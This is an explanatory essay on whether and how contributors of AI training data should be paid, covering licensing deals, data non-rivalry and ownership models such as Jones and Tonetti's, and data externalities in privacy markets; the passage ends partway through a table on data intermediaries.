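# Who should capture the value of models trained on contributed data

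## Who supplies the data, who builds the model and who is paid now

Most artificial intelligence models in use today are made by training, in which a computer adjusts a large mathematical function until it fits a collection of examples. The examples are things people have made or done, or records of their bodies, such as news articles, forum posts, photographs, songs and medical scans. The companies that train models sell the results, and the people behind the examples mostly get none of the proceeds. Economists, lawyers and campaigners disagree over whether these people should be paid and how to work out the amount. The question is now commercial as well as moral, because developers sign contracts for data, a few of them worth $200 million or more.

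### How data becomes a model

A model contains adjustable numbers called *weights*, and the largest models have billions of them or more. Training starts with the weights at roughly random values. The computer runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. The right answer for a diagnostic tool may be a radiologist's verdict on a scan, while for a language model it is the next word of the text, so nobody has to label anything.

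A model can keep the effect of a training example after the example is deleted, as a toy case shows. Suppose a tool predicts a number y by multiplying a measurement x by a single weight w, which is currently 0.5. The next example has x = 2 and y = 2, so the tool predicts 1. The squared error is (wx − y)², and its slope with respect to w is 2x(wx − y) = −4. Training subtracts the step size times the slope from the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the prediction for that example rises to 1.4. Deleting the example leaves the weight at 0.7, so every later prediction is still a little different because of it.

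Nobody could recover the example from the 0.7 alone, since many other training histories would lead to the same value. Large models sometimes do reproduce a training picture or passage, as Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. But usually the trace is too diffuse to follow. CQUniversity's *Is there a way to pay content creators* says that no clear line connects one training image to what the system later produces. The sure way to undo an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which for a large model costs about as much as the original training. Cheaper "unlearning" methods only approximate that result.

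So whoever controls data has something to bargain with before training and much less afterwards, unless the developer will want fresh data later.

### The parties

A *contributor* is a person whose work, behaviour or body is the source of the data. A *data holder* is an organisation, such as a hospital, publisher or platform, that controls the stored data and can grant access to it. The *developer* trains the model. A *user* is anyone who uses the model, whether or not they pay for it, and the *public* is everyone the model affects, including people who never use it. Jia and colleagues call the parties in the commercial chain generators, aggregators and monetizers, but they are largely the same people.

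One party can have several roles. A stock-photo company holds other people's pictures and may also sell AI-generated images made from them. Someone who types into a free chatbot is a user, and also a contributor if the developer trains its next model on the conversation. Data is also what economists call *non-rival*, meaning that many developers can use it at once without using it up, so a data holder can sell access to one developer and still have all its data.

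### Three things people mean by value

In the simplest sense, a model's value is the revenue its developer earns from subscriptions, business fees and advertising. Developers that pay contributors normally do so out of this revenue.

Users also benefit when a model is worth more to them than they pay for it. Economists call the difference *consumer surplus*. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $10, and someone who would pay $30 for the free version has a surplus of $30. This benefit is not cash, so nobody can pass it directly to data contributors such as photographers. A government could tax some of it, or a developer could capture some of it by charging more.

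The gain to society is broader still. It includes users' surplus, the developer's revenue minus its costs, and the effects on everyone else, such as illustrators who lose commissions or patients who are diagnosed sooner. A price change that drives no customers away doesn't change this total, because it only moves money between users and the developer.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of US adults how much money they would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. The answers measure surplus rather than total worth, because a person who gives up a good also saves its price (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*). The mean answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying the mean by the number of users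 and by twelve months gives roughly the annual totals in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, which rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. The median answer was only $11.40 in 2026, so a minority of users who value the tools highly account for most of the total.

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that the consumer surplus from generative AI was $97 billion in 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google made roughly $7 billion in US revenue from it (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Developers' revenue has grown very fast since, so the ratio of about fourteen to one applies only to 2024. It does fit an older pattern. Collis's slides cite a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that consumers received 97% of the gains from innovation in the twentieth century and firms 3%. If AI follows the same pattern, disputes over developers' revenue concern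 the smaller part of the value. None of these figures separates the contribution of training data from that of computing power and engineering.

A policy can also push the three kinds of value in different directions. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells photographers' pictures alongside images from an AI trained on those pictures. It compares a platform that pays contributors a share of its AI revenue with one that pays nothing for training, keeping the AI's quality and cost the same. Payment made the creators better off, and society as a whole too, because more customers got an image that matched their taste exactly. Customers were worse off, since the platform raised the price of human-made pictures and charged buyers of AI images the most they were willing to pay. The platform's profit also fell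 in cases where it would not have chosen to pay contributors. This is a theoretical model with two creators, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to ask anyone who promises that a scheme "creates value" which kind they mean.

### A photographer and a patient

One contributor might be a photographer who has uploaded several thousand pictures to a stock site, which licenses pictures to advertisers and publishers for a fee. Another might be a patient whose hospital gives a company access to their archived chest scan, which the company uses to train a tool that looks for tumours.

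In most countries, a photographer owns the copyright in a picture from the moment it is taken. Under Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service* (2020), in force until September 2023, photographers kept their copyright but gave the company a worldwide licence, which it could pass on to others, for "any reasonable business purpose", including developing new products. Shutterstock relied on that clause when it began selling training datasets in 2021 (Shutterstock, 2024). Photographers also gave up the *moral rights* that let an artist insist on credit or object to mistreatment of the work, and agreed not to act against a customer who misused a picture unless Shutterstock consented in writing. In January 2023 the company added a setting that lets contributors keep their work out of future datasets, but it does not affect models that customers had already trained. Courts have so far disagreed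 about whether developers who copy pictures from the web without a contract need the copyright owner's permission.

The patient usually has no contract with the developer, and did not make the scan, so copyright is no help. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law gives patients rights to know who is using their personal data, to obtain a copy and, in some circumstances, to object or have the data erased, with exceptions for research. Once the hospital has truly anonymised the scan, so that it can no longer be tied to a person, the law no longer applies to it and the hospital can share it on whatever terms it sets. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) observe in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that even where these rights apply, they come without any means of acting collectively or taking part in a market.

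Data protection law still has some force. In 2017 the UK Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had not properly told patients how DeepMind, Google's AI company, would use their records to test a system for detecting kidney injury. The complaint was about information and consent, and nobody ruled that the patients were owed money.

Neither the photographer nor the patient owns the facts. Copyright covers the photographer's image of a bridge, but not what the bridge looks like or the general knowledge that evening light is orange. The patient, the hospital and the radiologist have no claim on the fact that a shadow of a certain shape tends to be cancer. Developers mostly want general patterns like these from training, so the photographer and the patient each have some control over access to their records but almost none over what a developer learns from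 them.

### Who gets paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas used company filings, public announcements and press reports to compile a list of 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, and classified the ways buyers pay.

| Method | What the buyer pays for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, track or minute of film | HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title; independent music at €0.30 to €2 a track; video at $1 to $4 a minute |
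| Bulk licence | Access to a whole archive or feed, usually for a fixed time | News Corp and OpenAI, more than $250 million over five years; Reddit and Google, about $60 million a year |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of data | Scale AI's annotation platforms |
| Commission | New data made to order | Mercor, which hires experts to write training material and has revenue of about $450 million a year |
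| Open commons | Nothing; governments or volunteers bear the cost | Common Crawl's copies of the web; the Protein Data Bank |
| Implicit exchange | Nothing in cash; the user gets a free or cheap service | Platforms whose terms of service let them train on what users type |

They report that 7 of the 24 deals compensate the original creator and that the other 17 reward only intermediaries. The count of seven is sound, but the claim about the other 17 is too strong for their own evidence. They mark only nine of those as a plain "no". Seven more are unclear, partial, variable or not applicable, including a free public dataset and two purchases of company stakes or whole companies. The remaining deal is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over unauthorised copies of their books, which does pay creators (about $3,000 a book) but resulted from a lawsuit, not a sale.

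The nine also include people in different positions. News Corp's journalists draw a salary for the articles their employer licensed, and the complaint is that they get nothing extra. Reddit's users wrote their posts without pay. Tempus, an American health-data company, sold access to anonymised patient and genetic records for $200 million over three years, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record no payment to the patients.

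Jia and colleagues collected a larger set of 73 public deals and found only six that mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. Buyers and sellers disclosed a price in only 16 deals, for a total of $677.3 million. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero. That may well be right, but the evidence is thin, since only one of the six sharing deals has a published sum ($2,500). Any deal that shares revenue without disclosing it would also appear in this set as one that shares none.

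Direct payments are most common where the work comes in countable pieces and a middleman already knows whom to pay. HarperCollins, for example, splits its $5,000 a title equally with the author. Shutterstock, a stock picture company, pays contributors an average of 20% of what it receives for datasets, in proportion to how much of their material each dataset contains. Adobe and Getty Images also pay contributors for training, according to *Dream machine* (2026).

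The payments are small. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported that one photographer had used payment data to calculate a median of $0.0069 per picture, then multiplied it by the 615 million images in the library to get the headline total. A rough check gives a similar figure. Shutterstock's contracts with large developers were worth $25 million to $30 million each, and 20% of $25 million, spread over the whole library, is about 0.8 cents per picture.

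More recent evidence comes from letters to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a planned merger between Getty and Shutterstock, which Getty has since called off, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026). In the CMA's *Contributor responses to the interim report* (2026), Victoria Sergeeva, a professional with 16,960 items on Shutterstock, reported a single payment of $5.35 from its fund for AI licensing. A month earlier, Adobe had paid her a $286.70 bonus for the use of her work in training its Firefly image generator. She did not give the size of her Adobe portfolio, so the two sums are not directly comparable, and she was writing to oppose the merger. She also had no way of finding out which of her pictures Shutterstock had sold or how it had calculated the $5.35.

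The best-known exception among publishers is the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which shares 25% of what it earns from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta with its staff journalists through a yearly bonus (Brooker, 2026, *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*). Only the OpenAI agreement, signed in March 2024, covers training. The Perplexity and Meta deals let those companies draw on articles when they answer users' questions, so part of the bonus isn't payment for training.

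Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit the arrangement to union leverage, but French law had given the unions a basis for their demands. When France implemented the EU's 2019 copyright directive, it gave press publishers a *neighbouring right*, which is similar to copyright, and entitled journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the income from it. Le Monde used that phrase in its announcement of the OpenAI deal. The law does not fix a percentage, and the results vary. London Freelance Branch's *French unions at AFP get Google cash for journalists* reports that unions at the news agency AFP, negotiating over money from Google, secured €275 for each journalist, double the management's first proposal.

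The value of the journalists' 25% share at *Le Monde* is not public because the agreements are confidential, according to CJR's *A Battle over Donations in French Journalism* (2026). The paper has around 550 journalists, so an equal split would give each of them about €450 for every €1 million of licensing income. The percentage has no ceiling, according to Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*. In the United States, where journalists have no comparable right, most newsroom unions have never seen the terms of their employers' AI deals.

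## Data that many can use at once, and who should own it

Because data is non-rival, a hospital that has supplied its chest scans to one company can supply them to many others at almost no extra cost. With most property, such as a car, the owner no longer has it after selling it. The choice of owner therefore matters more for data than for cars, because an owner who refuses to share data can deprive many people of something that would have cost almost nothing to give them.

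### Rival and excludable goods

A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less of it for everyone else. It is *excludable* if someone can withhold it from people who haven't paid or don't have permission. The two properties are separate, and the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom classified goods by both, according to a commentary on data ownership from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University.

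A loaf of bread is rival, since two people cannot eat the same slice, and excludable, since the baker can keep it behind the counter. Charging for bread is useful because it directs a limited number of loaves to the people who most want them.

A patent covers an idea, such as a method of making a drug. The idea is non-rival, because a thousand factories can use the method at the same time. It is excludable only because the law lets the patent owner sue anyone who uses the method without a licence. In return for this protection, which usually ends after twenty years, the owner has to publish the method, so everyone can eventually use it.

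An archive of scans is also non-rival. The hospital can exclude people by encrypting the files and controlling who opens them. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, suggest that large datasets may be easier to withhold than ideas, because engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. But a buyer who has received a copy can make more copies for nothing, so after the first sale the hospital depends on its contract to limit copying, unless it lets buyers use the scans only on the hospital's computers.

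A public web page is non-rival too, apart from the small cost of sending it to each visitor. The publisher can put it behind a login, but then it is no longer public. Publishers can also use a file to ask automated crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request, and it doesn't affect copies already made. Public pages are therefore only weakly excludable, and existing copies are hardly excludable at all.

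Data can be non-rival in use and still lose value when more people have it. A list of households about to change insurer is worth a lot to the only insurer that has it and much less if all of them do. Farboodi and Veldkamp, in *A Model of the Data Economy*, call data "semi-rival" for this reason. The insurer's loss isn't necessarily a loss to society, since the households may get better offers, but it gives the insurer a reason not to sell the list.

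### Why no price is quite right

Suppose a hospital could assemble and label an archive of scans for $600,000. The archive would be worth $500,000 to a large developer, $200,000 to a smaller one and $50,000 to a university spin-off. Together they would gain $750,000 from it, so the archive is worth building.

Once the archive exists, letting the spin-off use it costs nothing and creates $50,000 of value. Any price that keeps out the spin-off or another potential user is wasteful, so the best price for existing data is zero. But a hospital that expects a price of zero will not spend $600,000 on building the archive.

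A single positive price doesn't solve the problem either. The hospital would take in $500,000 from one customer at a price of $500,000, $400,000 from two customers at $200,000, or $150,000 from three customers at $50,000, and none of these amounts covers the cost.

The hospital could charge each developer a different amount if it knew what each would pay and could stop them from reselling the data to one another. A government or charity could instead pay the $600,000 and open the archive to everyone, as governments do for the Protein Data Bank. Someone would then have to decide which archives deserve the money.

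Because another use of the data costs nothing, it is also hard to tell whether a data seller is overcharging. Economists usually look for monopoly power in the *markup*, the gap between a product's price and the cost of supplying one more unit. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, point out that this doesn't work for most data products, because one more unit costs nothing to supply. In the example, the hospital's whole $200,000 price would count as markup, even though the hospital was losing $200,000 on the archive.

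### Jones and Tonetti's model

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study how much the choice of owner affects the use of data. They compare an economy in which firms own the data their customers generate with one in which the customers own it. In their model, firms are both data holders and developers, and consumers are both users and contributors.

The simple version needs only two equations. A firm's output depends on its workers and its data:

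output = (data)^η × workers

The exponent η (eta) measures how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises output per worker by about 4%.

Data arises as a by-product. Every unit that a firm sells generates one unit of data, in the way that every trip in a self-driving car generates a record of the trip. A firm can learn from its own records and from a bundle of records from other firms:

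data = [α + (1 − α) × s × N] × output

Here N is the number of firms, s is the share of each firm's data that the others can use, and α is the weight on the firm's own data. The bundle is non-rival because all N firms use it at once. If data were rival, the firms would have to divide it among themselves.

With α = 0.5 and 1,000 firms, the bracket equals 0.5 if no firm shares data. If each firm shares half its data, the bracket becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250.5, so each firm has 501 times as much data to learn from per unit it sells. Raising 501 to the power 0.06 gives 1.45, a 45% increase in output. The extra output generates more data, which raises output a little further. Including all rounds of this feedback raises the exponent from 0.06 to 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064, and the total gain in output per person to 49%.

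Most of the gain comes from the first small amount of sharing. If each firm shares only 1% of its data, output rises by about 17%, while going from sharing half to sharing all of it adds less than 5%. The gain is also much larger with more firms, as sharing half the data raises output by 29% with 100 firms and by 12% with ten.

The exponent is the least certain part. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.06 mainly because it implies that data accounts for about 5% of national income, which they describe as a casual guess. They also found that doubling the number of training pictures for image-recognition systems, over a range of 10 million to 300 million, cut the error rate by 5% to 6%. That would suggest an exponent of about 0.08 only if halving the errors exactly doubles productivity, and they say there is no particular reason to believe this. Sharing half the data in the 1,000-firm example would raise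 output by 21% with an exponent of 0.03 and more than double it with an exponent of 0.12.

### Privacy and the fear of rivals

In the full model sharing also has costs, and the number of firms adjusts to how profitable they are.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, households dislike having other firms use their data, and the harm rises with the square of the share they use. If other firms use all of it, households are as badly off as if they had lost about 10% of their consumption. If other firms use half, the harm is equivalent to losing 2.5%. Jones and Tonetti set the harm high on purpose, and cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to hand over three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. They still find that the benefits of sharing outweigh the loss of privacy over a wide range.

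Firms worry instead that competitors who know more about their product are more likely to take over their market. In the model, a firm that sold all its data would have about a 20% chance each year of losing its business, or an expected life of five years. The risk rises with the square of the share sold, so going from 55% to 56% adds about four times as much risk as going from 12% to 13%. The online appendix to Jones and Tonetti shows that a firm stops selling when the income from selling a little more data equals the added risk multiplied by the value of the whole firm.

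When a new owner takes over a product, society keeps it but the old shareholders lose their investment. Firms therefore sell much less data than would be best for society. They also use all of their own customers' data because they give no weight to privacy.

If consumers own the data, they weigh their privacy against the money and don't care which firm survives. They sell to a dealer, who combines the records and sells the bundle to every firm. Competition among dealers keeps their profits at zero, so if a household receives $1 for a record and there are 1,000 firms, each firm pays a tenth of a cent for it.

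Jones and Tonetti compare both systems with a law that bans data sales and with the choice of an ideal planner, who knows everyone's preferences and wants the best overall result.

| Who decides | Share of data that other firms use | Consumption per person (model units) | Yearly growth | Welfare relative to the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 45.3 | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers | 49% | 44.7 | 0.79% | 0.995 |
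| Firms | 13% | 40.7 | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Nobody, because the law bans sales | 0% | 22.4 | 0.67% | 0.396 |

Welfare combines consumption, privacy and growth. A score of 0.925 means that firm ownership leaves households as well off as they would be in the best outcome if they had 7.5% less to spend.

The planner's 56% is the share of data, s, at which the gain from sharing slightly more equals the added privacy cost. Sharing slightly more raises the logarithm of consumption at a rate of 0.064/s and the privacy cost at a rate of 0.2 × s. These rates are equal when s² is 0.32, so s is about 0.56. Consumers sell a little less because firms in the model charge a third more than their costs. This markup limits what firms will pay for data to three quarters of its value to society, so s² falls by a quarter and s is 0.49.

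Firm ownership protects privacy somewhat, since firms share so little data. Jones and Tonetti value that benefit at about 3% of consumption, but they estimate a loss of about 10% because the data is used less well. A ban on data sales gives nearly the same privacy benefit but halves consumption. They add that a law allowing people to opt out of data sales could have much the same effect as a ban, if people who agree to sales lose privacy and receive no income in return.

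These figures come from the 2019 working paper. The published version, Jones and Tonetti (2020) in the *American Economic Review*, also concludes that consumer ownership can come close to the best outcome. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association (2020), firms sell their competitors just 25% of what consumers would choose to sell, which roughly matches the working paper's 13% against 49%. Conference slides by Jones and Tonetti from March 2020 give different figures, with sharing rates of 66%, 59% and 16% and welfare of 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343. The slides list the working paper's parameters, but the 66% and 59% fit an exponent of 0.08 and a smaller markup, so the table was probably left over from an earlier version.

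The ranking of consumer ownership above firm ownership holds up better than the exact numbers. Jones and Tonetti varied the privacy cost and the displacement risk widely and tried exponents of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. On average, welfare was higher under consumer ownership by 2.9%, 5.5% and 8.2% respectively. In the worst case it was 0.7% lower. Firm ownership gave higher welfare only where firms had little fear of being displaced and happened to sell about as much data as the planner would.

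### Promises of exclusivity

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain freely, a resource ends up in the same use no matter who owns it at the start. If that were true of data, efficiency would hardly depend on whether drivers or carmakers owned driving records.

Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm. If they could, a carmaker could pay each driver to promise not to sell to anyone else. A driver would accept at the right price, since one person's refusal makes no noticeable difference to competition between carmakers. If all drivers accepted, the result would be the same as under firm ownership.

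So their result supports consumer ownership together with something that prevents exclusive deals, either a law or people's inability to keep a promise of exclusivity. Ownership without that protection may achieve little. In a later article for a general audience, Jones and Tonetti say that people already give companies exclusive rights to their data as part of the exchange for Gmail and Tesla cars. Even if a law made customers the owners of their data, a company could put the same exchange into its terms of service.

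The fear of rivals is also stronger for some data holders than for others. Tesla trains its own driving software and would help Waymo by selling its records. A newspaper has less reason to worry. None of the AI companies that pay Le Monde publishes a competing newspaper, though readers may use their chatbots instead. Hospitals are in a similar position because they don't usually make diagnostic software. When they keep their records closed, the reason is more likely to be law, cost or worry about patients' reactions than the fear of rivals described in the model, and transferring ownership to patients would not necessarily remove that obstacle.

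Ownership isn't the only way to get data used widely. The economist Hal Varian, who long worked for Google, has argued that access to data may matter more than ownership. A law could force firms to share data, although the 2020 slides by Jones and Tonetti raise the possibility that firms would then collect less. Firms can also pool data by merging. In Jones and Tonetti's model, they would all like to become one economy-wide firm, which would use data fully but have no competitors.

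### How useful other people's data is

The large loss from a ban depends on a very large number of firms learning from one another. The model's settings imply between 84,000 and 100,000 firms, each of which finds all the others' records useful. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers aren't a formal calibration of the American economy, and that the model might fit a single industry such as radiology better. A single industry has far fewer firms, and the gain in the ten-firm example above was 12% instead of 49%.

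The Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that data is often useful only to the firm that collected it. It cites Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked engineers and executives what they could build with data exported from Facebook. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that the data was too incomplete to recreate Facebook and too specific to Facebook to have many other uses. The Center also cites the bankruptcy of the casino company Caesars Entertainment, in which assessors valued the customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but an official report warned that another company would struggle to combine the programme with its own.

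The commentary goes too far in saying that the model breaks down if firms cannot learn from each other. In that case the bundle drops out, each firm still has its own data, and the gain from sharing is zero. Sharing can still help when other firms' data is only slightly useful. If the weight on that data in the 1,000-firm example is 0.01 instead of 0.5, sharing half of it raises output by about 12%, because there is so much of it. With ten firms the gain would be only about 0.3%.

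How far data transfers depends on the kind of data. Jones and Tonetti themselves mention research on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved as the company gathered more weeks of data on a product but hardly improved as it added more products to the category. Pictures and text transfer much better. The image-recognition systems learned from millions of pictures that strangers had taken for other purposes, and language models learn from web pages that were also written for other purposes. Scans are probably somewhere in between, since hospitals use different machines and label their images differently.

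### Whether more data always helps

In the output equation, multiplying a firm's data by 501 raises output by the same percentage whether the firm starts with 100 records or a billion. Each additional record adds less output than the one before, but the gains never level off.

Farboodi and Veldkamp treat data as information that reduces forecasting errors. Those errors can never fall below zero, and they usually stay above it because some events are random. Suppose a shop's average squared error in forecasting its daily sales is 1 + 100/n, where n is the number of past records and the 1 is due to chance. A new shop with 100 records has an error of 2. If it gets 501 times as many records, its error falls to 1.002, close to the minimum of 1. An established shop with 10,000 records already has an error of 1.01, so the same multiplication reduces its error by about 1%.

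If returns level off like this, sharing mainly helps small and new firms, and an industry whose leading firms all have plenty of data loses little when they keep it to themselves. Jones and Tonetti suspect that the benefits they find for the level of output would remain, but they haven't shown it. The effect on long-run growth is more doubtful. In their model, a ban on sales lowers growth from 0.79% to 0.67% a year, and this small difference greatly reduces welfare because households value the distant future almost as much as the present. Removing only the growth effect would raise the welfare score of a ban from 0.396 to about 0.51.

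Farboodi and Veldkamp also treat data as an asset that firms store and that loses value over time. In the 2026 version of *A Model of the Data Economy*, they use this to explain why many apps are free, since a customer who pays nothing still supplies data that the firm can keep. Jones and Tonetti assume for simplicity that data becomes worthless at the end of each period, so firms have to keep buying it. An AI developer is in a stronger position because the weights retain much of what the model learned from the data, so the developer may have no reason to pay again.

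*Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021) extends the idea of non-rivalry by allowing the same data to be useful in more than one sector, not only to many firms in the same sector. It also criticises models in which growth stops when the population stops growing, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

### Data that somebody has to make

Consumers in the model create data simply by buying things. They need no payment for it, and the only question is how many firms get to use the data. The model therefore addresses one half of the pricing problem, the waste from keeping people out, but not the cost of making the data.

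That suits driving records, search histories and perhaps scans, which hospitals take to treat patients. It suits photographs and newspaper articles much less, because photographers and journalists do the work for pay. Even scans have to be labeled and checked before they are much use for training. Jones and Tonetti mention that firms can also spend money to produce data, as Waymo does when it test-drives cars in artificial towns, but they don't build this into their main model.

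Selling data can also take time and money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the case for consumer ownership to hold only where selling is easy and inexpensive. Few people would spend an hour negotiating over records that earn them a few dollars. The paper applies this condition to India, whose data protection law makes consent the main basis for using personal data. The country's Account Aggregator system lets people authorise the transfer of their financial records between institutions, and the paper interprets it as an attempt to make consent easy enough for data to be widely used. But consenting to a transfer isn't the same as selling, so the Indian case tests whether data can move easily, not whether people earn anything from it.

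*Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) adds firms' data-processing costs to a related growth model. When consumers own the data, the economy grows as fast as it would without these costs only if the model's parameters meet a certain condition. Otherwise it grows more slowly, and it makes no difference whether firms or consumers own the data.

### Who ends up with the money

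Under consumer ownership, firms in the model pay households about 4.8% of national income for their data. But because each customer gets a saleable record along with the product, firms raise their prices by the same 4.8%. Net of the data income, customers pay what they would have paid in an economy with the same number of firms and no payments for data. Households gain because firms learn from more data and make better products.

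The model cannot show whether some people would do better than others, because it has only one kind of household. This household does all the work, generates all the data, buys all the products and owns all the firms, so money that moves between firms and consumers stays within the same household. In reality, a patient with many scans may own no shares in a medical-software company, and its shareholders may never have supplied a scan. Two policies could both score 0.995 even if one paid the patients and the other paid only the shareholders.

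## Why one person's data sells for almost nothing

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people who own their data get paid for it because they can refuse to sell. But refusing helps them only if it keeps information from the buyer, and often it doesn't, because people resemble one another. A company that has a woman's genome already knows a good deal about her brother. Economists call this a *data externality*, meaning that one person's data affects other people because it reveals things about them. It lowers the price each person can get, and it can lead to sales that harm people who never agreed to them.

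### What one more record reveals

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform that buys data from its users, who are the contributors here. Each contributor has a *type*, a number the platform would like to know, such as how much the person would spend on a car. A contributor's data is their type plus random noise. *Leaked information* about a person is how much the purchased data reduces the platform's average squared error in guessing that person's type, whoever supplied the data.

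The platform gains one unit of money for each unit of leaked information, and each person loses v, their value of privacy. Since the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, it pays just enough to make someone willing to sell:

price = v × (leak if the person sells − leak if the person refuses)

The second leak comes from other people's data. A person suffers that loss either way, so the platform doesn't have to pay for it.

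Suppose that types have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and everyone values privacy at 0.5. One person's data cuts the platform's error from 1 to 0.5, so the leak is 0.5 and the price is 0.25. If two people have exactly the same type, their two records together leak 2/3 and one record alone leaks 1/2, so a person who refuses to sell prevents a leak of only 1/6. The price falls to 0.083 per record, and the platform pays less for both records (0.167) than it would pay for one person's data alone (0.25).

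If n people of the same type share their data, the information leaked about each of them is n/(n+1). If one person refuses, the leak about each, including the one who refused, is (n−1)/n, which is only 1/(n(n+1)) lower.

| People selling | Leak about each person | Leak that one refusal prevents | Total price if each sells alone | Total price if they could refuse as one body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
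| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 499.5 |

The 1,000 people lose the same amount of privacy in both cases, but the joint price is a million times higher. The platform could afford the joint price, since the data is worth 999 to it. This price gap is the main economic argument for organisations that bargain on behalf of many contributors.

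The total price of 0.0005 depends on people expecting one another to sell. Someone who expected everyone else to refuse would lose 0.25 by selling, and would turn down a tiny offer. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) describes a "divide and conquer" scheme that doesn't need this assumption. In the example, the platform would pay the first person 0.25, the second 0.083, the third 0.042 and so on, so that each would accept whatever the later people did. It would pay the 1,000 people about 0.5 in total, which is a thousand times more than 0.0005 but a thousandth of the joint price.

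### When the market buys too much

The sale to the platform in this example is efficient in the economist's sense, because the platform gains more than the contributors lose. The contributors are still worse off, but efficiency in this sense does not depend on who gets the money.

If everyone values privacy at 2 instead of 0.5, selling the data does more harm than good. A single person would ask 1 for data worth 0.5 to the platform, so there would be no deal. But 1,000 people of the same type would sell for a total of about 0.002. The platform would gain 999 and the contributors would lose 1,998.

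Acemoglu and colleagues show that the market works well if the people who value their privacy more than the platform values their information have characteristics unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise, some of these people may refuse to sell and still lose their privacy because others like them have sold, while others may sell because they have little privacy left to protect.

Even weak correlations between people's data can make a data market harmful overall. In one of their examples, ten people value privacy at 0.9 and sell their data, while another ten value it more. The correlation is 0.05 within each group. If it is 0.1 between the groups, the market does more harm than good once the second group values privacy at more than about 2.2, even though nobody in that group sells any data.

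Low prices are therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. If the 1,000 people cared ten times as much, the total price would rise only from 0.0005 to 0.005. Low prices don't show that people do care, either, because the model assumes a value of privacy rather than measuring it.

### Competing buyers and a trusted mediator

A second platform does not remove the problem, because people on each platform still reveal information about similar people there. Platforms can compete by attracting a smaller group, in which each person's data reveals less about the others. This raises the price of data, but it splits people between two networks when most would be better off on one. Acemoglu and colleagues find cases in which competition produces a worse overall result than monopoly. They find the reverse when the benefits of being on the same network are very large, because the threat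 that everyone will leave for the rival restrains each platform.

Non-rivalry also weakens competition among buyers. If several buyers offered good prices, people would sell the same data to all of them, and the buyers would then undercut one another when they resold it. Ichihashi (2019), in *Competing Data Intermediaries*, shows that buyers who expect this will offer little for the data.

Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose a trusted mediator. Everyone gives it their data, and it removes from the sellers' records anything that would help predict the types of people who refuse to sell. Suppose two people's types have a correlation of 0.5 and the second refuses to sell. The mediator subtracts half of the second person's record from the first person's and gives the platform only the result, which contains no information about the second person.

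The subtraction also removes information about the seller, and here it reduces the leak about the first person from 0.5 to 0.28. Acemoglu and colleagues state that a seller's own leak stays the same, which with two people is true only if both sell, and conclude that mediation never lowers the total gain to society. But if the first person values privacy at 0.5 and the second at 1.2, the total gain is 0.225 in an open market and 0.16 with the mediator. Mediation always does at least as well as closing the market, but it can do worse than leaving the market open. It also requires people who don't want to share their data to give it to the mediator.

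### An intermediary that resells the data

Bergemann and colleagues study an *intermediary* that buys data from a merchant's customers and sells it to the merchant, who uses it to set prices. Both payments depend on the share of the variation in customers' willingness to pay that the data explains. The merchant pays a quarter of this share for each customer. Each customer receives three eighths of the amount the share would fall without that customer's data.

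Suppose there are 1,000 customers who know their own tastes exactly, and half of the variation in their willingness to pay is common to all of them. The intermediary can sell the records with names attached, which lets the merchant set a price for each person, or without names, which limits the merchant to one price for the whole market.

| | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant pays the intermediary | 125.1 | 250 |
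| Intermediary pays the customers | 0.375 | 187.7 |
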